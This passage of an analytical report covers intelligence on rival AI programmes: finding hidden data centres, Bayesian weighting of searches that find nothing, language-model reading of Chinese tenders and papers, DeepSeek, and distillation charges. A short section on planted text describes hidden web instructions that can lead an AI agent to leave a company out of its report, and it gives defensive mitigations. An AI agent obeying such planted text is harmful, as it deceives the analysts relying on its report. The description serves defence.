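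An agency needs to know how often the software wrongly flags other buildings, as well as what share of real data centres it finds. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) cites a Chinese count of 633 very large and large data centres in 2023, most of them presumably doing ordinary computing. If the software wrongly labelled 5% of them as AI sites, analysts would have about 32 false leads to check by other means, not counting any factories it mislabelled.

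### Ways to hide a cluster

An ordinary industrial building is the cheapest disguise for a data centre. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) compares it with more exotic sites for a covert training run on 100,000 H100e. Underwater sites are feasible only under demanding conditions, mainly because large training runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance. A data centre in a mine or an excavated cavity is much easier to maintain, and its builders can pass off the digging as mining. An industrial building needs no unusual construction, and lorries and staff can come and go without attracting attention.

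A data centre's electricity demand can also be mistaken for that of other industry, because cryptocurrency mines and factories that run continuously have similarly large, nearly constant loads. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. A state could also avoid the public grid. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, with electrical outputs from tens to low hundreds of megawatts, so one or a few could supply 100,000 H100s. They consider a covert power supply on that scale difficult but feasible. Hiding the power supply also gets easier as chips improve. They cite a gain in energy efficiency of about 1.6 times a year, which would halve the power needed for the same compute in about eighteen months.

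Scher and Thiergart worry most about dispersal. If a developer can split a training run over 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each, each site needs only about 6 MW, which is smaller than any site Clymer's classifier found. Splitting a run is difficult because connections between sites are slower than those within one, but Google has trained Gemini models across several data centres. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, reports that Google DeepMind has found a way to train over distributed sites with about a hundredth of the bandwidth. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a government determined to break a treaty would readily accept a 30% cost increase, their illustrative figure for the 20-site split.

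They expect that a state could hide each of those clusters. It is less clear that the state could hide all twenty. If each site independently had a 5% chance of being discovered, the chance that outsiders found at least one would be 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. At 1% per site, it would be 18%. However, a single cluster of 5,000 chips looks like any small commercial data centre, and analysts who found one might not realise that it was part of something larger.

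A state may instead hide what a known data centre is doing, for example by declaring that it only runs finished models when it is also training new ones. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests a method for catching this, which works only if the state has agreed to a power meter that takes at least two readings a second. During synchronous training, the chips work in step, and an algorithm looks for the resulting pattern in each five-minute window. If the operator is disguising the pattern, one window is weak evidence, but alarms can be counted across the 288 windows in a day. With a false alarm rate of 1% per window, an honest site would trigger about three alarms a day, while a disguised run that triggered alarms in 5% of windows would produce about fourteen. In simulations, a rule based on this count wrongly flagged two of 2,000 honest runs after a day.

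### How the experts rate the chances

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* stresses how hard it is to hide a large site's chillers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more pessimistic. They consider satellite images and open-source information supplementary tools, either very limited in scope or clearly possible to evade. The two judgements are compatible, since Epoch AI mostly studies companies that build in the open, while Baker and colleagues assume a government determined to cheat.

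Baker and colleagues also see drawbacks to hiding a data centre. Few companies know how to build under water. An underground or disguised site needs more accomplices than an open one, and any of them may talk. Koopmanschap and Barten take a middle position, that satellites would find most sites of 10,000 H100e that nobody was trying to hide, but that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site of between 10,000 and 100,000. They think hiding 100,000 would be difficult, and say their figure of 10,000 rests on Clymer's analysis alone.

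Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors should track chips from the factory rather than rely on finding data centres. That is sensible under a treaty that gives inspectors access to factory records. Without such a treaty, an agency must estimate the number of smuggled and Chinese-made chips, and the error in those totals is larger than the cluster it is looking for. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil and colleagues (2024) sort ten ways of detecting violations by the access they require. A state watching a rival on its own can use only those that need little or no cooperation.

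None of these judgements is a probability. Nuclear proliferation researchers have published a model that produces one. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), the chance of detecting a secret programme depends on an index, *RAI*, of how far detection technology is ahead of the technology for hiding:

Pr(detection) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−0.4 × *RAI*))

When neither side is ahead, the index is zero and the chance of detection is 50%. The chance rises to 90% at an index of about 5.5. The model then multiplies the rate of secret attempts by the chance of missing each one, and adds up the results over the planning period. With one attempt every twenty years on average, the expected number of undetected attempts in a decade is 0.05 at 90% detection and 0.25 at 50%.

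The 0.4 figure is the weak point. The modellers chose it to match the roughly 90% detection probability that the International Atomic Energy Agency aims for, which is a target, not a record of programmes caught and missed. Nuclear inspectors also have legal access to declared sites and look for materials with few other uses, so assuming 90% for AI would be far too generous.

### What a silent search is worth

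An analyst can still work out how much a search that finds nothing should change her estimate. Suppose that before the search she puts the chance that a rival is running a covert AI project at 10%. Suppose also that the search has an 80% chance of detecting the project if it exists, and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm if it doesn't.

Imagine 1,000 such situations. In 100 of them the project exists, and the search finds 80 and misses 20. In the other 900 it raises 45 false alarms and is silent 855 times. Silence therefore occurs 875 times, and a project exists in 20 of those, or 2.3%. An alarm occurs 125 times, and 80 of those are real, or 64%. Bayes' theorem gives the same result for silence:

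P(project | silence) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

where *p* is the initial probability, *d* the chance of detection and *f* the chance of a false alarm. The table keeps *f* at 5%.

| Initial probability | Chance of detection | After silence | After an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 80% | 2.3% | 64% |
| 10% | 30% | 7.6% | 40% |
| 1% | 80% | 0.2% | 14% |
| 50% | 80% | 17% | 94% |

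If a search has only a 30% chance of finding a hidden project, finding nothing hardly changes the estimated probability that the project exists. Two officials who start with that probability at 1% and 50% will still disagree after the same alarm, though the one who started at 1% should now take the possibility seriously.

The chance of detecting a rival's data centres depends on their size and whether they are disguised. An agency might reasonably put it near 80% for an undisguised 100 MW site and near zero for twenty disguised 6 MW sites. A search that finds nothing is then substantial evidence against the large site but almost no evidence against the small ones.

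A second search that found nothing would cut the 2.3% to 0.5% only if it were independent of the first. If the first search failed because the cluster is in a mine, another year of satellite images will fail for the same reason. A different kind of evidence, such as suppliers' records or grid data, is more useful than additional images.

### Beijing Military City

*Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, an essay published online, leaves out this kind of calculation. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The essay builds on *Financial Times* reporting about a high-security military complex in south-west Beijing, which covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon, and shows signs of underground construction. It argues that the complex could hide a data centre campus because it is big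 enough, its military purpose explains the guards, and satellites can't see what is underground.

All of that would be equally true whether China is hiding an AI project there or building only a military headquarters. Suppose the chance of seeing a huge, guarded site with tunnels is 95% in either case. The evidence then multiplies the odds by 95/95, or 1, which leaves the probability unchanged. The size comparison is weak too. The essay compares the complex with 92 acres for Meta's planned campus in Louisiana, but that figure matches the four million square feet of floor space that Meta announced, not the area of the site.

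The argument also resembles the Air Force's position during the missile gap, since it treats a lack of visible evidence as what good concealment would produce. Good concealment does make detection less likely, which is a reason not to lower the estimate much when satellite images show nothing, but it can't justify raising the estimate.

Evidence raises the probability that a data centre is hidden under a military headquarters only if that evidence is more likely with a data centre there than without one. An underground data centre would still have to release its heat, which for 100,000 H100s means getting rid of about 130 MW through vents, cooling towers or water. Useful evidence would include power lines or a substation much larger than a headquarters needs, warm exhaust on winter nights, and orders for chillers and generators sized for that load. A headquarters may have bunkers and computers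 of its own, so a modest amount of any of these would change the probability little.

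## Using language models to read a rival's technical sources

Analysts learn how well a rival's engineers use their chips mainly from papers, patents, government tenders, job notices and forum posts, because satellite images can't show it. Much of the Chinese material has never appeared in English, and there is far more of it than a small team can read. A language model can read all of it, so the number of analysts, which limited the CIA in 1960, matters less here than how reliably the model reads.

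The work has six steps: finding the documents, translating them, extracting the claims and figures, linking the people and organisations, comparing the claims with earlier ones, and writing an assessment. Errors build up, so if a tool got each step right 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, only about 74% of its findings would be free of errors after all six steps (0.95^6). Researchers have measured how well tools perform the first step much better than the other five.

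### Searching the web in other languages

To test how well AI systems search the web, researchers write questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. One asks for the title of a Chinese television drama and gives only facts about its actors, such as the home town of the leading lady's husband. Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025) wrote 289 such questions about the Chinese-language web for *BrowseComp-ZH*. They kept a question only if its answer did not appear on the first page of results from Baidu, Bing or Google. The best of more than 20 systems answered 42.9% correctly, and many scored below 10%.

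The systems tested date from early 2025 and are long out of date, but one result is still a useful warning. DeepSeek's R1 model answered 23.2% of the questions correctly without web search and only 7.6% with it. Presumably the pages it found led it to abandon correct answers it would otherwise have given.

The questions also have little to do with AI research. Film and television account for 15.6% of them and academic papers for 2.4%, or about seven questions. A high score would be weak evidence that a system can find an obscure paper on training methods.

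| Test | Date | Language | Questions | Best score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseComp-ZH | April 2025 | Chinese | 289 | 42.9% |
| K-BrowseComp | June 2026 | Korean | 300 | 45.7% |
| HyperBrowseComp | October 2026 | 13 languages | 423 | 31.7% |

These scores don't form a trend, because each group tried to write questions that were hard for the models of its day. In *K-BrowseComp*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.1 did much worse on the Korean questions than on the original English test. Models from South Korea's national programme did worse still, scoring at most 10.3%, so native fluency in Korean isn't enough to do well on these questions.

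*HyperBrowseComp* (Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues, 2026) also compared a model with people. Native speakers of Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese, who could use the web but not AI, got 15 of 30 questions from the test right. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best of the five models tested, got 13 of the 30 right. The people and Gemini both solved eight of the same questions, so together they solved 20. The people spent an average of 89.5 minutes on each question, and Gemini averaged about 18 minutes per question over the full test.

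A model that is wrong more than half the time can still save work if its wrong answers are quick to spot. An analyst who takes ten minutes to check each answer, and searches for herself only when the model fails, would spend about 61 minutes per question instead of 89.5 at Gemini's success rate on those 30 questions. She would probably also solve more of them.

An analyst can check a model's answer only when the model finds something. Intelligence questions often have the form "Has any laboratory in the country published on this?", and then a failed search looks the same as a true "no". As in the search for hidden data centres, if a tool finds existing evidence only 32% of the time, a search that finds nothing should hardly change an analyst's estimate.

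The models failed most often when the evidence was a graph, plot or image, which is how technical papers tend to present their key results. Scores also depended on the search engine. When an outside search service replaced the developers' own, the score for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 19% to 27%, while Gemini 3.7 Flash's fell from 32% to 22%. An agency may not want to send its questions to Google, since they would reveal what it is looking for. If it searches a private copy of the web instead, the published scores may not apply.

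### A watch list built by hand

Before language models were good enough, analysts told their software what to look for. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, built a pilot system to monitor Chinese work towards "general" AI, meaning AI that can cope with unfamiliar situations. The researchers listed general signs of progress, worrying research areas, and 100 to 200 search terms in Chinese and English, including the names of selected scientists. Software searched databases of papers, news feeds and the web for these terms, and people sorted through the results (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022, *China's Advanced AI Research*).

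Xiamen University once hosted a well-known project to build an artificial brain, but a 2017 survey of such work dropped the university from its list. Searches in 2021 found a new AI institute there with an unusually high number of tenure-track posts, joint papers with China's largest technology companies, and professors who talked openly about general AI. Hannas and colleagues say they found no major programme, only signs that the university was moving back towards the subject.

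In 2021 a new computing centre opened in Wuhan, and a state research institute used it for a large model that handled text, images and sound. Hannas and colleagues were late to notice Wuhan's AI work, although they already held some of the evidence. While compiling a list of Chinese research grants in 2020, they had found one of more than $10 million to a Wuhan scientist, when the average was around $118,000. They left it out of their totals as an outlier. One Wuhan school had also ranked first or second in the country for AI papers in both 2015 and 2020.

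A language model could probably have flagged the Wuhan grant as odd. But someone still had to decide that it deserved a week of an analyst's time, and everyone had learned from the list to look for particular words and people.

### Language models and military tenders

CSET later used a language model for part of the reading. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, publishes requests for proposals, which invite companies to bid for contracts, and award notices, which announce the winners. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) applies the same approach to more than 9,000 requests for proposals from those years.

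CSET first filtered the award notices with a long list of Chinese keywords. It then classified each remaining notice as AI-related or not in two separate ways, by applying a second set of keywords to the title and by using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. CSET accepted the classification if both methods agreed; otherwise, a person read the notice and decided.

The model was meant to make up for a crude word list. The word list classified a title as AI-related if it contained words as general as "data", "software" or "server", and as unrelated if it contained "equipment" or the single character 电 (electricity), which is also the first half of the Chinese word for "electronic". Because the two methods are so different, they rarely make the same mistake, and their disagreements are a good guide to which titles a person should check.

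No model could recover a notice that the first filter had removed. The filter's list of terms includes one Chinese language model, Huawei's PanGu, but not DeepSeek, so a tender that mentioned DeepSeek would get through only if it also used a general term such as "large model", as most such tenders probably did.

GPT-4.1 mini also translated the requests and extracted the details of each project. Translations of single terms can mislead. 集群 can mean a computing cluster or a swarm of drones, and CSET's list translates 集群通信 literally as "cluster communication", though the usual English term is "trunked radio", the kind police forces use. 通用人工智能 can be translated as "artificial general intelligence" or as "general artificial intelligence", which Hannas and colleagues prefer because it implies a more modest goal. The word order could lead an English reader to mistake a modest research plan for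 an attempt at human-level AI.

Probasco and colleagues checked a subset of the translations by hand and consulted the Chinese originals of the requests they analysed closely. Neither study gives an error rate, though supplying one would have taken little work, because a modest random sample can limit the plausible error rate for a whole collection. If an analyst checks *n* randomly chosen records and finds no mistakes, she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

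| Records checked, no errors found | Highest plausible error rate | Wrong records among 9,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% | about 860 |
| 100 | 3.0% | about 270 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 90 |

Such a sample leaves out documents that the filter wrongly rejected. To estimate how many there are, the analyst has to sample the rejected documents as well.

Linking organisations took more human effort than classifying documents. In the award notices, 439 suppliers had won at least two contracts. McFaul and colleagues looked up each one's website and business registration and credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent companies, which reduced the number to 338. Without that step, they would have undercounted the biggest suppliers' contracts. They relied on what companies disclose about themselves and concede that many firms without declared state ownership almost certainly have informal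 ties to the state. A language model can process the websites faster, but it can't identify owners that no source names.

Missing data can distort comparisons over time. CSET lacks some of the contract notices from the first four months of 2023, so a program that charted the notices by month would show a jump in May 2023 that may never have happened. McFaul and colleagues avoid this by comparing only May to December in both years. They then describe a rise from 1,039 notices to 1,249 as 16%, when it is 20%. Software can easily recalculate every percentage in a draft, which would have caught this error.

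Military tenders are limited evidence about frontier AI because most are for small sums and they show what the military wants, not whether the product works. They are better evidence of which models the military uses. In April 2026, the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* announced a CSET study of the PLA's purchases of language models.

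### Writing the assessment

The search tests have answer keys, but a judgement such as "this laboratory is six months from matching our best model" can't be checked until the six months have passed. Comparing a model's assessments with an analyst's therefore takes time. Asking both to forecast a past event from documents available before it is faster, but a model trained after the event may have learned the outcome from its training data. A fair trial requires either using a model whose training data end before the event, which will be old and weak, or recording both sides' forecasts now and scoring them later.

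Until someone has run enough of those trials, it is sensible to let the model draft and have the analyst take responsibility for each judgement. She should also be able to point to the source passage that supports each factual sentence.

### What the agencies are reported to use

American agencies have disclosed little. A *New York Times* story that the NZ Herald reprinted in June 2025 describes a CIA tool that creates virtual versions of foreign leaders to help analysts assess the real leaders' positions. Nobody can check such a tool's accuracy until the real leader acts. The story also says that models can pick out the most interesting intercepted communications for people to read. The Pentagon awarded OpenAI a $200 million contract the same month, but the uses OpenAI listed were mainly administration, procurement and cyberdefence.

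China started earlier with open sources. Hannas and colleagues trace its network for collecting foreign scientific and technical literature back to 1958, and estimate that it is 100 to 1,000 times larger than American efforts. The estimate supports their case for an American equivalent, and they give no count that readers could use to check it. But even if the true ratio were ten to one, Chinese analysts of American AI would have a larger and more experienced organisation behind them than their American counterparts.

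Reports on the PLA's use of language models draw on both documents and sales claims. The fullest account is *Artificial Eyes* (2025) by Recorded Future, a company that itself sells intelligence. The report warns that anyone selling such tools has a reason to exaggerate.

| Claim | Who makes it | Outside support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The PLA has an open-source intelligence tool based on DeepSeek | a Chinese defence contractor that says it supplied the tool | Recorded Future calls such use "likely" |
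| Military researchers adapted Meta's Llama model for open-source intelligence | the researchers, in a June 2024 article | none for the performance they claim |
| Military tenders ask for tools built on DeepSeek | the tenders themselves | several groups have read them |
| Contractors are switching to Chinese chips only | the contractors, according to one analyst of several hundred tenders | Reuters could not confirm it |

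The tenders are the strongest evidence in the table. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counts dozens of procurement documents over six months of 2025 that explicitly specify DeepSeek-based tools. Sunny Cheung, a Jamestown fellow, made the claim about chips in an interview with Reuters, whose story BusinessWorld carried. He also worked from six months of tenders, so the two accounts probably share evidence. But Reuters also found demand for Huawei chips in its own review of tenders and patents.

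The developers of the adapted Llama model say in the same article that current language models invent facts too often for direct use in open-source intelligence. Whether the PLA's analysts heed this warning is unknown.

### DeepSeek as a test

DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value as investors decided they had overestimated how much compute a good model needs. For a year, DeepSeek had been publishing free papers in English that explained why a good model could need less.

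| Date | What DeepSeek published | What a reader could have concluded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2024 | a paper on mathematics with GRPO, a cheaper way to train a model by rewarding correct answers | it was working on reasoning, and cheaply |
| May 2024 | V2, with weights, which uses only 21 billion of its 236 billion parameters for each token | its low prices might reflect low costs |
| August 2024 | a description of its own cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips | it had far more compute than most start-ups |
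| November 2024 | a preview of a reasoning model | it was about ten weeks behind OpenAI's first one |
| December 2024 | V3, with weights and the chip-hours for its final training run | it could train a strong model on about 2,000 chips |

GRPO later became the main training method for R1, the model that set off the panic. Agencies therefore did not need to steal or even translate anything to learn about the method. Specialist outlets also covered DeepSeek, and ChinaTalk ran a translated interview with its founder in November 2024. The 2023 and 2024 tenders that CSET analyzed already included military requests for DeepSeek's models, but CSET did not publish that finding until 2026.

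So the failure was mostly one of attention, partly because of watch lists. A list drawn up in 2022 could not include a company founded in 2023, and two of the three research areas on Hannas and colleagues' list were brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces. The investors who sold Nvidia shares had not anticipated DeepSeek, but American agencies may have done so and said so in secret.

It is less clear that a language model would have done better. Thousands of papers claim large gains in efficiency. Suppose 5,000 appear in a year, ten of them matter, and a tool flags 90% of the important ones and 5% of the others. The analyst would receive nine important papers and about 250 others. That is far fewer than 5,000, but nothing would distinguish DeepSeek's work from the rest.

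Analysts could have judged DeepSeek's progress from evidence other than its paper. DeepSeek had cut its prices sharply, and anyone could download V2 in May 2024 and measure what it could do and how much compute it used. CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation came sixteen months later. A standing rule to test any open-weight model whose makers claim a large gain would have cost a few thousand dollars per model, and it would have let analysts measure the gain instead of arguing about the paper.

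The papers didn't give DeepSeek's total stock of chips, its training data or the cost of its failed experiments, and the V3 report states that its cost figure excludes earlier research. An agency would have needed other sources for this information.

### Invented, slanted and planted material

Language models sometimes cite documents that don't exist, or real documents that don't support the claim. HyperBrowseComp required its question writers to submit the web address, the exact page or timestamp, the date of access, and a short account of how the evidence leads to the conclusion. An agency can require the same of its software and save a copy of each source. A simple program can then cheaply catch invented quotations by checking that each one appears word for word in the saved copy. The program can't tell whether a genuine quotation supports the claim, so a person who reads the source's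 language has to check a sample of the quotations.

A second model can do some of the checking. In HyperBrowseComp, each model graded its own answers, and changing the grader moved total scores by at most 0.8 percentage points. But the graders had the correct answers, which an analyst studying a rival does not have.

Saved copies also let readers check quotations after the sources go offline. The tenders that Probasco and colleagues quote are no longer online, and the study doesn't cite individual documents because they are sensitive, so readers have to write to CSET to check a quotation.

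Political bias in language models is a problem for both Chinese and Western analysts. Researchers at a Chinese police university worry that ChatGPT could bring "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work. Zoe Haver, who wrote Recorded Future's study, told the *New York Times* that a model trained on reports full of Communist Party ideology would produce intelligence with the same bias. A Western analyst who uses a Chinese open-weight model to summarise Chinese documents may get a summary that omits what Beijing's censors dislike. To catch such bias, the analyst can give the same document to models from different countries, compare the claims they extract, and read the original wherever one list is missing an item. Matching lists are weaker evidence than they look, because models often learn from the same texts or from each other.

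Planted documents are the most worrying possibility, because they can mislead even a reader who understands them perfectly. In November 2023, researchers at China's Academy of Military Science warned that rivals could use generative AI to produce fake technical documents and mislead Chinese analysts. Recorded Future points out that Chinese counterintelligence could use the same tactic against Western analysts. CIA analysts once accepted Khrushchev's boast about mass-producing missiles. He had to make that claim in person, but a state could now post a thousand fake papers, supported by invented authors, references and forum discussions.

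Planted text can also target the AI agent reading it. A web page may hide instructions in white letters on a white background, and the agent may follow them, for example by leaving that page's company out of its report. Analysts can reduce this risk by converting pages to images of what a person would see, and by allowing the agent that reads outside text only to return extracted claims.

To detect a false claim, an analyst should look for consequences that are expensive to fake. DeepSeek's figure for V3 is a good example. Besides the 2.788 million chip-hours, the company reported 14.8 trillion tokens of training text and 37 billion parameters in use for each token. By a standard rule, training takes about six calculations per token for each parameter in use:

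6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

The H800 chips that DeepSeek used can do 989 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, so in 2.788 million chip-hours they could have done at most 9.9 × 10²⁴. The training run would have needed a third of that maximum, or about a sixth of the maximum for 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster. Real training runs achieve similar fractions, so the figures are consistent. A forger who knew the rule could also produce consistent figures, but he couldn't forge the weights, which anyone could download and test. Claims published without weights deserve more suspicion, and for those the analyst can check whether the authors had published before the document appeared, whether other researchers have reproduced the result, and whether the laboratory bought the equipment it describes.

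### When the documents disappear

A rival can also publish less, or publish only at home. In April 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, which Hannas and colleagues used to rank research centres, cut off foreign subscribers from several collections, including dissertations and conference papers. China has also tightened its control over what its military and intelligence agencies disclose about their purchases, according to the NZ Herald story. Recorded Future could often see that the military had bought generative models and servers, but could not always tell what they were for.

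An automated system can easily miss this, because it keeps producing reports from whatever it can still reach. If half of the tenders vanish, a chart based on them will show Chinese military interest in AI falling by half. Analysts can check for this by logging how many documents each source returns each month, on all subjects. If tenders for boots and office furniture fall as steeply as tenders for AI, the source has closed. If only the AI tenders fall, the military may be buying less or just publishing less, the same ambiguity as with records of smuggled chips. Analysts can also run identical searches from inside and outside China, or ask a partner in a third country to do so, and compare the results.

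## How long algorithmic advances stay secret

A laboratory that stops publishing can still discover better methods, and outsiders then have little to observe. Methods are harder to detect than a cluster of 100,000 chips, which needs suppliers, a building and a power line, but they can spread when researchers change jobs. GRPO, the training method behind DeepSeek's R1, is a few lines of mathematics that a researcher can remember and take to a new employer. The Chinese government seems to worry about this. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief from the America First Policy Institute, cites a report that DeepSeek's researchers had to hand in their passports.

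### What a hidden advance is worth

Analysts combine chips and know-how in one quantity:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

To express a hidden gain in efficiency as time, an analyst asks how long the field normally takes to improve by the same factor:

months = 12 × ln(hidden gain) ÷ ln(yearly growth in efficiency)

A secret threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency gives a 12-month lead if efficiency normally triples every year, but only about seven months if it normally grows sixfold. The length of the lead therefore depends as much on the growth rate as on the size of the secret gain, and published estimates of the growth rate differ enormously.

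Epoch AI studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is roughly a threefold efficiency gain a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. The study covered only pretraining. Post-training has improved a great deal since, which makes a sixfold annual gain more plausible.

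*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing capability level falls. For each level, Scher fitted a line through the models that reached it with the least training compute. The median result was a 16-fold reduction a year, and his preferred weighted average was 60-fold. He called it a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes. It relies on estimates of training compute that developers mostly don't confirm, and it counts models that learned from a stronger model's answers as efficient.

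| Efficiency growth per year | Source | Worth of a hidden threefold gain | Compute needed to match a seven-month-old model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8-fold | bottom of Epoch AI's interval | 22 months | 71% of the original |
| 3-fold | Epoch AI's central estimate | 12 months | 53% |
| 6-fold | illustration | 7 months | 35% |
| 16-fold | Scher's median | 5 months | 20% |
| 60-fold | Scher's weighted average | 3 months | 9% |

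For a rival that is behind, the relevant rate is the catch-up rate, because the rival is trying to reach a level that others have already reached. The last column shows why the choice of rate matters. If a developer trails by seven months with a fifth of the leader's compute, Epoch AI's rate implies that it must have found something the leader hasn't. At Scher's median rate, a fifth is about what the developer should need, so its progress doesn't imply a secret advance.

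Adding these months directly to a rival's position would overstate its progress, because the frontier also advances as developers buy more chips. If efficiency triples every year and the compute in the largest training runs quadruples, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. A hidden threefold efficiency gain, equal to a year of algorithmic progress, then moves a developer forward by only a little over five months.

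### How methods get out

Advances spread fastest when they are published. DeepSeek described R1's training in January 2025, and within a week a group at Berkeley reported reproducing its effect on a number puzzle for about $30. Copying a method at full scale takes longer. In September 2025, DeepSeek released a model with its "sparse attention" design, which reduces the computation and memory that long texts require. Z.ai had adopted the design by the time Chan (2026) testified to Congress the following April, so it reached a competitor's model in less than seven months.

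OpenAI's o1 is the best-known case of a withheld method that others reproduced. The company released a preview in September 2024 and showed that a model trained to reason at length before answering did much better at mathematics and programming. It didn't explain how it trained the model, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later and published R1, along with its training method, a little over four months after the o1 preview.

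DeepSeek released its own reasoning model within months of o1, but it had less to reproduce than that gap suggests. It was already working on similar methods, having published GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, seven months before o1 came out. OpenAI had also kept its secret since well before o1's release. In November 2023 Reuters reported on an internal project called Q*, which it later identified as a forerunner of o1. Counted from then, the secret lasted at least a year, and for most of that year competitors had only rumours that the approach worked.

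Researchers also carry methods with them when they change jobs. Mahmood cites a 2022 estimate that about 38% of top AI researchers at American companies took their first degree in China, and treats this mainly as an espionage risk. He has much less evidence of espionage than of people moving. Part of it is a joke among lab staff that their employer is the leading Chinese AI lab because of all the spying. He cites only one conviction from the AI industry. In January 2026 a jury found Linwei Ding guilty of stealing thousands of pages of Google's trade secrets in 2022 and 2023. Ding boasted about replicating Google's platform for running ten thousand chips together, and knowing how to do that is engineering knowledge more than a training method. The case also shows how late the public learns about theft, and nobody has shown that any Chinese model benefited from it.

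Competitors can also estimate a model's size from the product. Chips read a model's active parameters from memory for every token, so the speed of a service limits how many active parameters the model can have. An H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes a second. If a service running on eight of them writes 100 tokens a second to one user, the model can have at most about 270 billion active parameters of one byte each. Some services draft several tokens at once, which loosens the limit. Price is a weaker clue because companies sell at a loss. These methods give rough sizes. Zvi, for instance, puts the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3 at the upper end of the possible sizes for Anthropic's Claude Opus and near the bottom of those for Mythos. The methods reveal very little about how a company trained its model.

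### Distillation as a rival explanation

A small capability lag may mean that a rival's researchers are good, or that they trained their models on the answers of the leader's models. This technique is called distillation, and companies routinely use it on their own models. Toner (2026) told the Senate that Google distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from its larger ones, and that academics distil commercial models in their research. American companies' terms of use forbid customers to build competing models this way.

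In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI made the strongest official accusation of distillation so far. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It calls distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development. The companies allegedly used "transfer stations", grey-market intermediaries that hide where a request comes from, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

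There is good evidence that someone extracted a lot of data. In February, Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them and Moonshot for over 3.4 million, which leaves very few for DeepSeek. The evidence that the models were built with this data is much weaker. In their account of DeepSeek, the agencies list twelve American models that they say it distilled "to train their R1 and V3 models", but at least eight of these, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after the original R1. The agencies may mean later updates that kept the same names, but then the list doesn't explain the original R1, which caused the panic of January 2025.

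They also call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it omits the true cost of the distilled data. If that means the price DeepSeek paid, the omission is small. Ten billion tokens at $15 per million, a common price for a strong model's output, cost $150,000, or less than 3% of the total. Ten billion tokens is also less than a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion that V3 trained on. A small, well-chosen set of answers can still matter a great deal in post-training, where developers use far less data, but it can't replace pretraining.

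The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee went further in November, finding that "much" of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Their report draws on the agencies' advisory, so the two documents are closer to one accusation than two, and part of the report is classified. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* mentions another of the committees' concerns, that American data-labelling companies supply training data to Chinese developers. Such data would help a Chinese model without any extraction, and an analyst could easily mistake its effects for distillation.

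Most of the public denials have come from the Chinese government. The Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless but also said that distillation is common practice, which reads more like a defence of it than a denial. According to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*, Moonshot declined to comment. DeepSeek's researchers gave a more specific denial in the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. They denied training R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained some of those models' answers. Not all Chinese sources back the ministry. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a former ByteDance researcher who called distillation a shortcut that spares laboratories from building their own data pipelines.

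The ministry's charge of double standards has some merit. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

### Did Moonshot copy Fable?

Kimi K3 is the most closely argued case. On 22 July, six days after the model's release, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop it. He said the company used an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models.

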